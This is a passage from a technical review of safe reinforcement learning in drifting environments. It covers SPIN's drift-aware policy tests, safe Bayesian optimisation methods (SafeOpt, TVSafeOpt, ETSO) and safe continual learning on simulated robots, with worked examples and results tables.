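where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose the controller chooses a fan speed once a day and has picked low 20% of the time. A candidate would pick it 60% of the time. A low-fan day that saved 10 units then counts as 10 × 0.6/0.2 = 30, and a high-fan day that saved 4 counts as 4 × 0.4/0.8 = 2. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6, exactly what the candidate would have saved. Individual estimates are far from this average, however, so the forecast needs a good measure of its own uncertainty.

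SPIN estimates the uncertainty of its forecast with the wild bootstrap, a method from econometrics. It takes the gap between each estimate and the fitted curve, randomly flips the signs of some gaps, and adds the gaps back to the curve. This produces an artificial history that could just as well have occurred. SPIN fits a new curve to this history, makes a new forecast, and repeats the whole process 500 times. The spread of these forecasts shows how far the original one may be off. Some episodes in SPIN's data are noisier than others because different policies collected them. Flipping signs preserves these differences because each gap keeps its size and stays in its own episode. A simpler bootstrap would shuffle the gaps among episodes, which assumes that all episodes are equally noisy.

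### A worked example with five episodes

Suppose SPIN has five past estimates each for the trusted policy and two candidates, A and B. Candidate B has the same estimates as candidate A, but in reverse order. For simplicity, the fitted curve is a straight line.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Forecast for episode 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
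| Candidate A | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Candidate B | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

For candidate A, the line rises from 5.0 to 7.0, and the gaps are +0.1, −0.3, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1. Flipping the signs of the first and fourth gaps gives an artificial history of 4.9, 5.2, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.1. The forecast from that history is 7.88, which is 0.38 higher than the original forecast.

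Five gaps allow only 32 combinations of signs. SPIN divides the change in each forecast by a standard error computed from the same artificial history as that forecast, then sorts the results. A 2.5% tail would contain less than one of the 32 combinations, so this example uses 10% on each side, which gives a cut-off of 1.81. The original forecast has a standard error of 0.19, so the margin is 0.35. All three rows have the same gaps and therefore the same margin.

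SPIN deploys candidate A because its lower bound of 7.15 is above the trusted policy's upper bound of 5.35. It rejects candidate B, whose lower bound is 4.15. A method that assumes no drift would compare averages instead. With ordinary t-intervals at the same level, candidate B's lower bound is 5.42 and the trusted policy's upper bound is 5.21, so the method would deploy candidate B just as its score is about to fall below the trusted policy's.

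Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true future performance with a probability that tends to $1-\alpha$ as the number of past episodes grows, but the theorem doesn't give the probability for any finite number of episodes. The theorem assumes that episodes are independent, whereas SPIN uses earlier results to choose later policies. SPIN also reuses old test data in later tests, which narrows the intervals but makes the tests dependent on each other.

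### Tests on a recommender and a diabetes simulator

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated tasks. In the first, a recommender system suggests products to a user whose interest in each one follows a seasonal cycle. The trusted policy recommends products in proportion to their initial rewards.

The second task uses an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day for a virtual patient. The policy calculates insulin doses from blood glucose, meal size and two adjustable constants. In the trusted policy, these constants are close to the best ones for the patient's initial condition. The patient's body parameters then oscillate between two sets of values, which changes traits such as insulin sensitivity.

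Both tasks ran at four speeds of drift, from 0 (none) to 3, with a safety level of 95%. The rival method has a similar safety test but compares average past performance. Chandak and colleagues tried 1,000 settings of each algorithm at each speed and averaged over all of them, because a user can't count on finding the best one. In the recommender task, the algorithms deployed a policy worse than the trusted one this often:

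| Speed of drift | SPIN | Method that assumes no drift | Trend forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

SPIN stays close to the 5% target but exceeds it at the two higher speeds. The last column shows that forecasting alone isn't enough, because without a test the learner also acts on bad forecasts.

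The method that assumes no drift fails most often when drift is slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes past performance fluctuate more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the method keeps the trusted policy more often. Slow drift leaves the intervals narrow but in the wrong place. So an operator can't assume that a method built for a fixed environment is safe when the environment changes slowly.

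SPIN's caution lowers its reward when nothing changes. At speed 0, its normalised improvement over the trusted policy was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the rival. At speed 1, SPIN scored 0.28 and the rival 0.12. In the diabetes task, Chandak and colleagues report that both methods improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target. The paper shows these failure rates only in a chart.

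The drift in both tasks was a smooth oscillation, which suits SPIN because it builds its curves from sine and cosine waves. The fit was still imperfect because Chandak and colleagues deliberately gave SPIN only a few waves and the diabetes simulator's equations distort the trend. The results therefore suggest that SPIN tolerates a somewhat inaccurate curve, but neither task included a sudden change.

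### What one abrupt switch does to the forecast

SPIN assumes that the performance of every policy follows

$$\rho(\pi,M_i)=\phi(i)\,w+\xi_i ,$$

where $M_i$ is the environment in episode $i$, $\phi(i)$ is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, $w$ contains their weights and $\xi_i$ is independent noise with mean zero. Tomashevskiy criticises the use of linear regression, but the model is linear only in the weights, and the curve itself can bend. The more serious restriction is that the same weights have to describe both the past and the future.

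A more common assumption limits how much the environment can change per episode, but Chandak and colleagues show why this wouldn't help much. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, total discounted reward can't exceed 100. If transition probabilities shift by a total of 0.001 per episode, their bound allows performance to change by 9.9 each time, and they give an example in which such a bound is exact. They therefore make an assumption about performance itself, which is that it follows a curve across episodes. An operator can check whether the curve fits past episodes but can't check in advance whether it will fit the next one.

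Suppose SPIN deploys candidate A and new servers go live the next morning. The candidate then scores 3 instead of the forecast 7.5. Nobody could have predicted this drop from past records, so the lower bound of 7.15 gave no protection.

Once the data include the new conditions, a forecast based on the trend can reveal a drop in performance sooner than an average. For example, a policy might score 6 in each of 20 episodes and then drop to 3, while the trusted policy stays at 5. Without noise, a straight-line forecast for the first policy falls below 5 after two episodes at the new level, while a plain average takes eleven.

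An upward jump has the opposite effect. Suppose a new air conditioner raises a policy's score from 2 to 4.8, with 20 episodes at each level. The fitted line predicts 5.55 for the next episode, and even the lower bound, with an error probability of 2.5%, is about 5.2. SPIN would then replace a trusted policy that scores 5 with one that scores 4.8, because the fitted line turns a single jump into a steady rise. Fitted waves can also mislead, because they repeat and so may predict the return of conditions that have ended for good.

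Chandak and colleagues exclude such cases, giving a damaged robot and upgraded sensors as examples. They also exclude drift that the agent causes, so the theorem wouldn't cover fan bearings that wear out faster at high speed.

### Replacing the trend

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, tested Prognosticator, which fits a trend to past estimates as SPIN does but has no safety test. They simulated a year of recommendations with eight seasons and used Prognosticator to forecast the following year. Its forecasts were far off in some seasons, and also when it had little data.

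OPFV matches dates instead of extending a curve, so it predicts next July from last July's records. A separate model of the rewards corrects for some of the remaining differences. On data from the video app Kuaishou, policies trained with OPFV reached an average score of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator. The standard deviation was about 0.6 over ten runs, so the gap is only about one standard error. OPFV has no safety test either, and last July's records wouldn't help with servers installed in May.

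Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, keep the safety test and drop the forecast. Their system manages a shop's stock. A language model writes ordering rules, and the system replays each rule on past demand to see how much cheaper it would have been than a reference rule. It deploys a new rule only if

$$\text{lower bound on the past saving}\ \ge\ \xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the most by which savings in the coming period may differ from those in the replay. If a rule saved at least 1.0 in the replays, an allowance of 0.8 lets it through and an allowance of 1.5 keeps the reference in place.

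This condition allows sudden changes, as long as they shift the saving by no more than $\xi_t$. Choosing $\xi_t$ is difficult. Huang and colleagues propose estimating it from earlier periods, so a change larger than any on record could still break the guarantee. They report that their rules beat five standard ones in 83% of comparisons on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. These figures don't measure how often a deployed rule did worse than its reference.

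*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reweights past data to match present conditions. Its safety proof assumes that the learner can detect any drift immediately and recalculate the weights. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by a bounded amount.

### The exploration that remains

When SPIN rejects a candidate, it keeps running the trusted policy and collects more data, so all its exploration comes from the randomness of the policy in use. That policy must take every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, because importance sampling divides by the action's probability. A policy that always runs the fans on high wouldn't qualify as a trusted policy, since it would need to run them on low now and then, even on the hottest afternoons. SPIN adds a bonus for randomness when it searches for candidates, to keep later policies from becoming too predictable.

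Data from a trusted policy with only a little randomness provide evidence only about similar policies. Suppose the trusted policy runs the fans low in 5% of hours, chosen at random. For a candidate that would do so in 7% of hours, the weight on the day's last reward has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.2, so the estimate is hardly noisier than a direct measurement. For a candidate that would run them low half the time, the mean square is about $2\times10^{17}$, because nearly every day gets a weight close to zero and an extremely rare one gets an enormous weight. SPIN could approve the first candidate after a reasonable number of days, but it could not approve the second with any realistic amount of data. In practice, SPIN has to change the policy in small steps, and the policy falls behind if the environment drifts faster than those steps allow.

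Other methods limit the size of policy changes directly. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps each new neural-network policy close to the current one, and was tested on Atari games, whose rules stay the same. SPIBB, described in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), follows the trusted policy for any state and action with fewer than a set number of trials in the data, and allows improvements elsewhere. If the environment changes, that count may include outdated trials.

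Huang and colleagues' method needs no random actions, because a shop that knows its past demand can calculate what any ordering rule would have cost. The server-room controller can't do this, because it has only bandit feedback, meaning it sees only the results of the actions it took.

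## Tuning a drifting system while staying inside an estimated safe region

SPIN evaluates new policies by reweighting old data, whereas engineers tuning a machine usually adjust a few numbers in a fixed control rule and test them by running the machine. Since similar settings tend to give similar results, a learner can start from a setting known to be safe and work outwards. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into SafeOpt, an algorithm for systems that don't change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduced TVSafeOpt, which adapts SafeOpt to systems that drift.

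### How SafeOpt extends the safe region

Suppose the server-room controller runs the fans at low speed until the room reaches a switching temperature, and at high speed above it. A higher switching temperature saves more electricity, but the room must now stay at or below 27 °C all day. Each trial lasts one day. Its safety value is 27 minus the day's highest temperature, and a setting is safe if this value is at least zero.

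SafeOpt would tune the switching temperature and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. It adjusts the parameters of a policy and doesn't learn which action to take in each state. It also assumes that one trial has no effect on the next, so heat left in the racks overnight would violate that assumption.

SafeOpt models the unknown safety value as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, and the correlation usually falls as the settings get further apart. After a few trials, the model gives an expected value and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. Each round then has four steps:

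1. SafeOpt calculates a lower and an upper bound for each setting by going a certain number of standard deviations below and above the expected value.
2. It extends the safe region. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound for a setting $x$ already in the region, a new setting $x'$ may join when $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge 0$. Here $d$ is the distance between the settings and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, limits how steeply the safety value can change.
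3. Within the region, it looks for settings that could be the best and for settings whose trial could extend the region further.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.

For example, suppose the safety margin at a switching temperature of 22 °C has an estimated lower bound of 2.4 degrees, and raising the switching temperature by one degree reduces the margin by at most 1.5 degrees. The estimated safe region then extends to 23.6 °C. If a trial at 23.5 °C gives a lower bound of 1.5 degrees, the region grows to 24.5 °C.

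Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe. The proof requires a safe starting point, a valid $L$ and a bound $B$ on the function's roughness, as measured by the kernel. It also uses very wide intervals. For $\delta = 0.05$, they extend at least 363 standard deviations by round 100, even if the trials can reveal very little about the function. In practice, people use far fewer. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, chose two and described this value as widely used.

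Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on functions drawn from the model it assumes and on recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe setting. For the rat data, they fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations, but a doctor starting a new treatment would have no such records.

The original SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated for each setting, so its safe region can grow but never shrink. If the owner installs more servers, SafeOpt still treats 24.5 °C as safe, however hot the room gets.

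### Letting old measurements lose their weight

TVSafeOpt adds time to the kernel, so that two measurements are strongly correlated only if they are close in both setting and time. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used

$$k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_1$ sets the scale for distance between settings and $\sigma_2$ the scale for time. The algorithm keeps all its data, but old measurements gradually stop narrowing the intervals. This avoids a fixed cut-off on how much data to keep, although someone still has to choose $\sigma_2$.

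A small example shows how quickly certainty fades. Before any trials, the expected value is zero and the standard deviation is 1. Measurements have no noise, and $\sigma_2 = 10$, so the time part is $k = \exp(-d^2/200)$ after $d$ steps. One trial measures a setting at 1.0 above the safety threshold. If the learner gathers no further data, the setting's expected value after $d$ steps is $k$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The lower bound is two standard deviations below the expected value, or $k-2\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The last column shows how far the safe region extends from the tested setting, in units of $\sigma_1$.

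| Steps since the trial | Expected value | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Reach of the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.06 | none |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.98 | none |

By step 5, the learner is no longer allowed to use the setting, although it has seen no sign of danger. It has to test the setting again by step 4 or abandon it. If a second trial at step 4 also measures 1.0, permission lasts for another six steps instead of four, because two equal readings suggest that the value is changing slowly. Permission also lasts longer when the margin is larger. A setting measured at 0.5 above the threshold would be allowed for only two steps, and one measured at 2.0 above it would be allowed for eight.

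TVSafeOpt doesn't schedule such repeat trials. Like SafeOpt, it picks the most uncertain setting among those that could be best or could extend the safe region. A setting that performed well earlier qualifies once its confidence interval has widened, but a reliably safe setting with a mediocre reward may not. Unless trials at nearby settings cover it, that setting can drop out of the estimated safe region, and the learner can then no longer use it as the fallback an operator would want.

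### The safety theorem and its speed limit

The full version of TVSafeOpt also uses an explicit limit $L(t)$ on how much any safety value can change between step $t$ and the next. The lower bound in round $k$ is

$$\ell_k=\max\big(\ell_{k-1}-L(t-1),\ \mu-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the current expected value and standard deviation, and $\sqrt\beta$ is the number of standard deviations. The algorithm can therefore rely on the old bound, reduced by the largest possible change, or on a new bound from the Gaussian process, whichever is higher. A setting joins or stays in the region only if a bound from the previous region, minus the allowance for distance and a further $L(t)$, is at least zero.

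In the example, a limit of 0.05 per step would extend permission from four steps to 15, because the old bound would fall by only 0.05 per step. A limit of 0.2 would shorten it to three, because the extra deduction would outweigh the slower decay.

The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in the safe region meets every constraint at every step. In terms of the measures used for CMDPs, this amounts to zero positive violation under drift, a much stronger guarantee than the net totals that Wei and colleagues bound for Triple-Q. It assumes the following:

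- The operator knows a suitable kernel and the bound $B$, which now also covers roughness over time.
- The operator knows valid limits on change between settings and between steps. The limit on change over time must hold for every setting, including those the learner has never tried.
- The measurement noise has mean zero and no heavy tails.
- At least one starting setting is safe. Li and colleagues state that its safety value must be above zero, but their proof uses a value of at least $L(0)$.

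The theorem doesn't explicitly rule out sudden change, but allowing for it makes the learner extremely cautious. With the kernel from the example, a function can change by at most about $0.1B$ in one step, so a sudden drop of 1.0 needs a $B$ of at least 10. Without noise, $\sqrt\beta$ equals $B$, so the learner must use ten standard deviations instead of two. One step after the trial, the Gaussian process gives a lower bound of just under zero. The explicit limit doesn't help either, because $L(t)$ has to be at least 1.0 whenever such a drop is possible. A learner prepared for this drop would immediately have to stop using the setting.

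Li and colleagues' second theorem is about reward and applies only after the system has stopped changing. It shows that TVSafeOpt eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best one it could reach while keeping a safety margin equal to the sum of all the limits $L(t)$. If the limit is 0.05 at each of 100 steps, that margin is 5. If no setting is that safe, the theorem compares TVSafeOpt's result only with the starting settings.

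### When no setting remains

The safe region becomes empty if no safe setting exists any more, or if the algorithm can't prove that any setting is safe. In both cases TVSafeOpt stops. The theorem still holds, since it covers only settings inside the region, but the servers still produce heat, so someone has to choose a fan setting without its guarantee.

Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), an algorithm by Holzapfel and colleagues, relies on a backup controller, such as the manufacturer's default settings, that must be safe under all conditions that may occur. ETSO explores for a fixed number of rounds with a version of SafeOpt and then keeps the best setting it has found. Throughout, it compares each new measurement with its model's prediction. If the gap is too large, it returns to the backup controller, discards nearly all its data and starts exploring again. It also sets a new safety threshold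 slightly below the backup controller's latest score, so the safety requirement can become less strict after a change.

The safety guarantee assumes that ETSO detects every change that matters, that a minimum time passes between changes, and that the setting in use when a change occurs doesn't cause a failure. So it doesn't cover a crash in the first trial under new conditions.

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO on the Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter that flew a figure of eight in each trial. The algorithms tuned four numbers that control how the quadcopter corrects errors in its position. For the most dangerous change, the researchers weakened a lower-level controller that keeps the quadcopter at the right angle, after the planned exploration had ended. They reduced its strength to 65% in simulation and to 40% on the real quadcopter, with these results:

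| Method | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring without a limit | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, exploring for a fixed number of rounds | none | 2 of 10 runs |
| ETSO | none | none in 10 runs |

The simulation shows that exploration caused the crashes. SafeOpt was safe if it had already settled on a setting, but always crashed if it kept trying settings that had been safe before the change. On hardware, even the settled version crashed twice. Holzapfel and colleagues note that the settings used in one flight affected the next despite a pause between flights, which violates SafeOpt's assumption of separate trials.

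The hardware result is encouraging but weak. If ETSO and one version of SafeOpt were equally likely to crash, and two of their 20 runs did, both crashes would be SafeOpt's about 24% of the time. ETSO's ten runs without a crash are also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26%. Limited battery life kept each run to at most 20 rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term use.

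### Simulated tests of slow and irregular drift

Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with ETSO and SafeOpt on two problems. The first was an artificial problem with two adjustable numbers, where the safe settings formed a disc of radius 1 that slid one unit to the side and back every 50 steps. The second was a simulated gas compressor station with three compressors. The algorithms had to meet a changing demand for gas while keeping the flow through each compressor within operating limits that also changed. The compressors wore down over time, which raised their power consumption. The data for these changes came from an earlier doctoral thesis.

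The tests don't count unsafe trials. They measure how many unsafe settings each algorithm wrongly includes in its safe region, whether or not it tries them. Coverage is the share of truly safe settings that the region includes. The table sets one method in each test to 100:

| Test and method | Unsafe settings in the region | Coverage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving disc: SafeOpt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
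| Moving disc: ETSO | 15.6 | 69 | 26 |
| Moving disc: TVSafeOpt | 0.01 | 79 | 33 |
| Compressors: approximate optimisation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compressors: SafeOpt | 10.8 | 64 | 196 |
| Compressors: TVSafeOpt | 3.2 | 39 | 278 |

The figures are averages over five runs for the disc and ten for the compressors. "Approximate optimisation" replaces the compressors' curved operating limits with straight lines.

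On the moving disc, TVSafeOpt almost eliminated unsafe settings and still had lower regret than SafeOpt. ETSO was less safe because its trigger responds poorly to slow, continuous change. At step 170, for example, it did not detect that its starting setting had become unsafe. The test also broke ETSO's assumption that its backup is always safe, because the starting setting, which served as the backup, sometimes lay outside the disc. The result therefore shows that ETSO needs a reliable backup, but it does not show that ETSO fails when it has one.

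In the harder compressor test, TVSafeOpt had about 70% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt, but its regret was 42% higher because it identified fewer of the safe ones. Li and colleagues left ETSO out of this test because the irregular changes set off its trigger so often that its safe region quickly became empty. Such a trigger can also react too little to gradual drift.

TVSafeOpt's remaining violations matter because, under the theorem, there should almost certainly be none. But the experiments may not have used the version of the algorithm that the theorem covers. Li and colleagues consider the limits on change, $L(t)$, hard to estimate in practice and describe a simpler version that uses only the Gaussian process's lower bound. They list kernel settings for both tests but no values for $L(t)$, so they probably ran the simpler version. The tests are evidence that letting certainty fade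 over time reduces violations, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

### When the assumed speed of change is wrong

The time scale $\sigma_2$ determines how long a setting stays permitted without being retested. In the example with one measurement at 1.0, permission lasts a little under half of $\sigma_2$, or four steps for a scale of 10 and 37 steps for a scale of 80. Suppose the true safety value falls by 0.05 per step, so the setting becomes unsafe after step 20. With a scale of 10, the learner has to retest or abandon the setting long before then. With a scale of 80, it could still choose the setting from step 21 to step 37, unless trials of that setting or nearby ones had revealed the decline.

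A scale that is too short causes the opposite problem. With $\sigma_2$ = 2, the lower bound drops below zero after one step. If the learner started with only this setting, its safe region would be empty before the second trial.

For the compressors, Li and colleagues set the time scale to 80 days for most of the functions, about as long as the whole run. They also report that the reward changed significantly between iterations. An overly long time scale may therefore explain some of the remaining violations, but they didn't report testing other scales.

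*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on the kernel's settings, and cites work from 2019 in which wrong settings led to violations. Methods that assume no drift already had this problem. Methods that model drift also need a time scale, which is harder to choose because data from a quiet period can make a long one look right until the first sudden change.

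*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) drops the unknown bound $B$, which has no direct physical meaning, and bases safety on limits that engineers can interpret more easily. In the server room, such a limit might be 1.5 degrees of room temperature per degree of switching temperature. To cover drift, an operator would also need a limit on how much warmer the room can get from one day to the next at the same setting. A clogging filter might add a hundredth of a degree a day, while a new rack of servers might add three degrees overnight. A limit of three degrees a day would rule out any setting that keeps the room less than three degrees below 27 °C, even on the many days when only the filter changes.

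## Simulated robots that are damaged while they learn

The learners in the earlier sections go wrong after a change because they rely on old data, but neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. When a network trains on one task and then another, training on the second overwrites weights that the first task needs, and the network abruptly loses its old skill. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it may also make a network forget how to stay within a safety limit. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used remedy.

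In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared eight algorithms on simulated robots that lose and regain legs, or switch tasks, while they learn. They don't claim a bound on constraint violations for any of the algorithms.

### Two robots that lose legs and an arm beside a mug

The first robot, HalfCheetah, has one front leg and one back leg and runs in a straight line. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Its cost is 1 at each step where it runs faster than 3.21 metres per second, and 0 otherwise. The researchers change its body after every million steps, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact.

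The second robot, Ant, has four legs and goes through the same sequence, but it loses both back legs or both front legs at once. Its speed limit is 2.62 metres per second, and it earns an extra point per step for staying upright.

In the third test, a robotic arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, with 2 million steps for each task, and then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. An episode lasts 500 steps and continues after the mug falls, so the total cost can reach 45,000 if the mug falls at the start.

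*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the robot tests, where only mass or friction changed, a robot could learn a single policy that worked under all conditions. The later version therefore uses drastic changes, such as removing HalfCheetah's back leg, which forces it to crawl instead of walk. As a result, the tests resemble sudden breakdowns and repairs more than gradual wear.

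### How the algorithms treat cost

All eight algorithms train a neural network that chooses the robot's actions. The baseline, proximal policy optimization (PPO), ignores cost. After each batch of steps, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits the gain from moving an action's probability far from its old value. It then discards the batch and collects a new one, so old data can't distort its learning as they distort OptPess-LP's.

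Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, also learns in small steps but checks the expected cost of each one. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, or how much more reward an action brings than the current policy $\pi_k$ averages from the same state, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected discounted cost, $d$ is the limit, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. The averages use states that the current policy visits, so they are accurate only if the new policy behaves similarly.

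Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds $d$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The HalfCheetah test used $\delta$ = 0.01. With the common choice $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the total discounted cost can't be more than 100 if each step costs at most 1. The theorem also assumes that the decision problem stays the same, so it doesn't cover a robot that loses a leg between two updates. Even in fixed environments, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) explains, CPO tends to swing around the limit and overshoot it, partly because its cost estimates are noisy.

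Lagrangian PPO instead puts a price on cost with a Lagrange multiplier. A variant called CPPO-PID borrows its price rule from industrial controllers:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the latest excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of excesses and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost. The ordinary multiplier uses only the running total, and in the earlier server-room example it took ten days to end an excess of 3 hot hours a day. With $K_I$ = 0.1, $K_P$ = 0.5 and $K_D$ = 0, the multiplier starts at 1.8 and reaches the required 3 on the fifth day, which cuts the total excess from 30 hours to 15.

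### How elastic weight consolidation protects old skills

The remedy of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. While the network trains on a new task $B$ after an old task $A$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_{A,i}\big)^2 .$$

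Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary training loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of the old task. The constant $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above) sets how much the old task counts. The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how important the weight was to the old task. To calculate it, the algorithm runs the old policy and averages the squared derivative of the chosen actions' log-probability with respect to the weight.

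Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Suppose a weight $\theta$ was 0 after the old task, and the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which alone would move it to 1. With the penalty, it settles at $1/(1+\lambda F)$. An important weight with $\lambda F = 9$ moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one with $\lambda F = 0.1$ moves to about 0.91.

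In their test on sequences of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, whereas agents with EWC learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on image classification, in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

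EWC contains no notion of safety, so Coursey and colleagues combined it with PPO in three ways:

- PPO+EWC adds the penalty to PPO and ignores cost.
- Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward at every step.
- Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone but divides each sample's contribution to $F_i$ by one plus its cost. It protects weights behind safe actions and lets those behind unsafe ones change more freely.

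For HalfCheetah, the factor of five makes it pointless to exceed the speed limit. At the limit, the robot's reward is at most about 3.2 per step, so running faster would increase the reward only above 8.2 metres per second.

CF-EWC changes much less. On the two running robots, the cost of a step is 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. If a robot speeds nearly all the time, CF-EWC roughly halves every $F_i$, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. It also doesn't discourage violations in the current task.

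The eighth algorithm, experience replay, trains PPO on an equal mixture of old and new data. It ran out of memory on Ant and the arm.

### Results on the running robots

Coursey and colleagues ran each algorithm with five random seeds. The tables below give averages over all tasks, with standard deviations where the paper reports them. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the range of rewards. Total cost is the sum of the recorded costs per visit. The results for HalfCheetah are:

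| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
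| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

Total cost is useful for ranking the algorithms, but it isn't the number of unsafe steps. On the intact robot, PPO's final reward was 3,892. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot must have averaged at least 3.9 metres per second, well above the limit. Over a million steps it should have broken the limit hundreds of thousands of times, but the paper gives a total cost of 20,007, so the recorded costs are probably averages taken at intervals.

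Total cost also differs from constraint violation, because it includes cost that the limit permits. CPO, Lagrangian PPO and CPPO-PID aim for a cost of at most 25 per episode. Safe EWC instead penalises every unsafe step, so its lower total cost partly reflects a stricter goal.

PPO's total cost was about 15 times CPO's and 19 times Safe EWC's. The difference in total cost between CPO and Safe EWC was much smaller than the variation between runs. On the intact robot, Safe EWC was clearly better, with a cost of 433 ± 138 compared with 832 ± 89 for CPO. Without the front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 359 ± 613 and CPO's was 39 ± 39.

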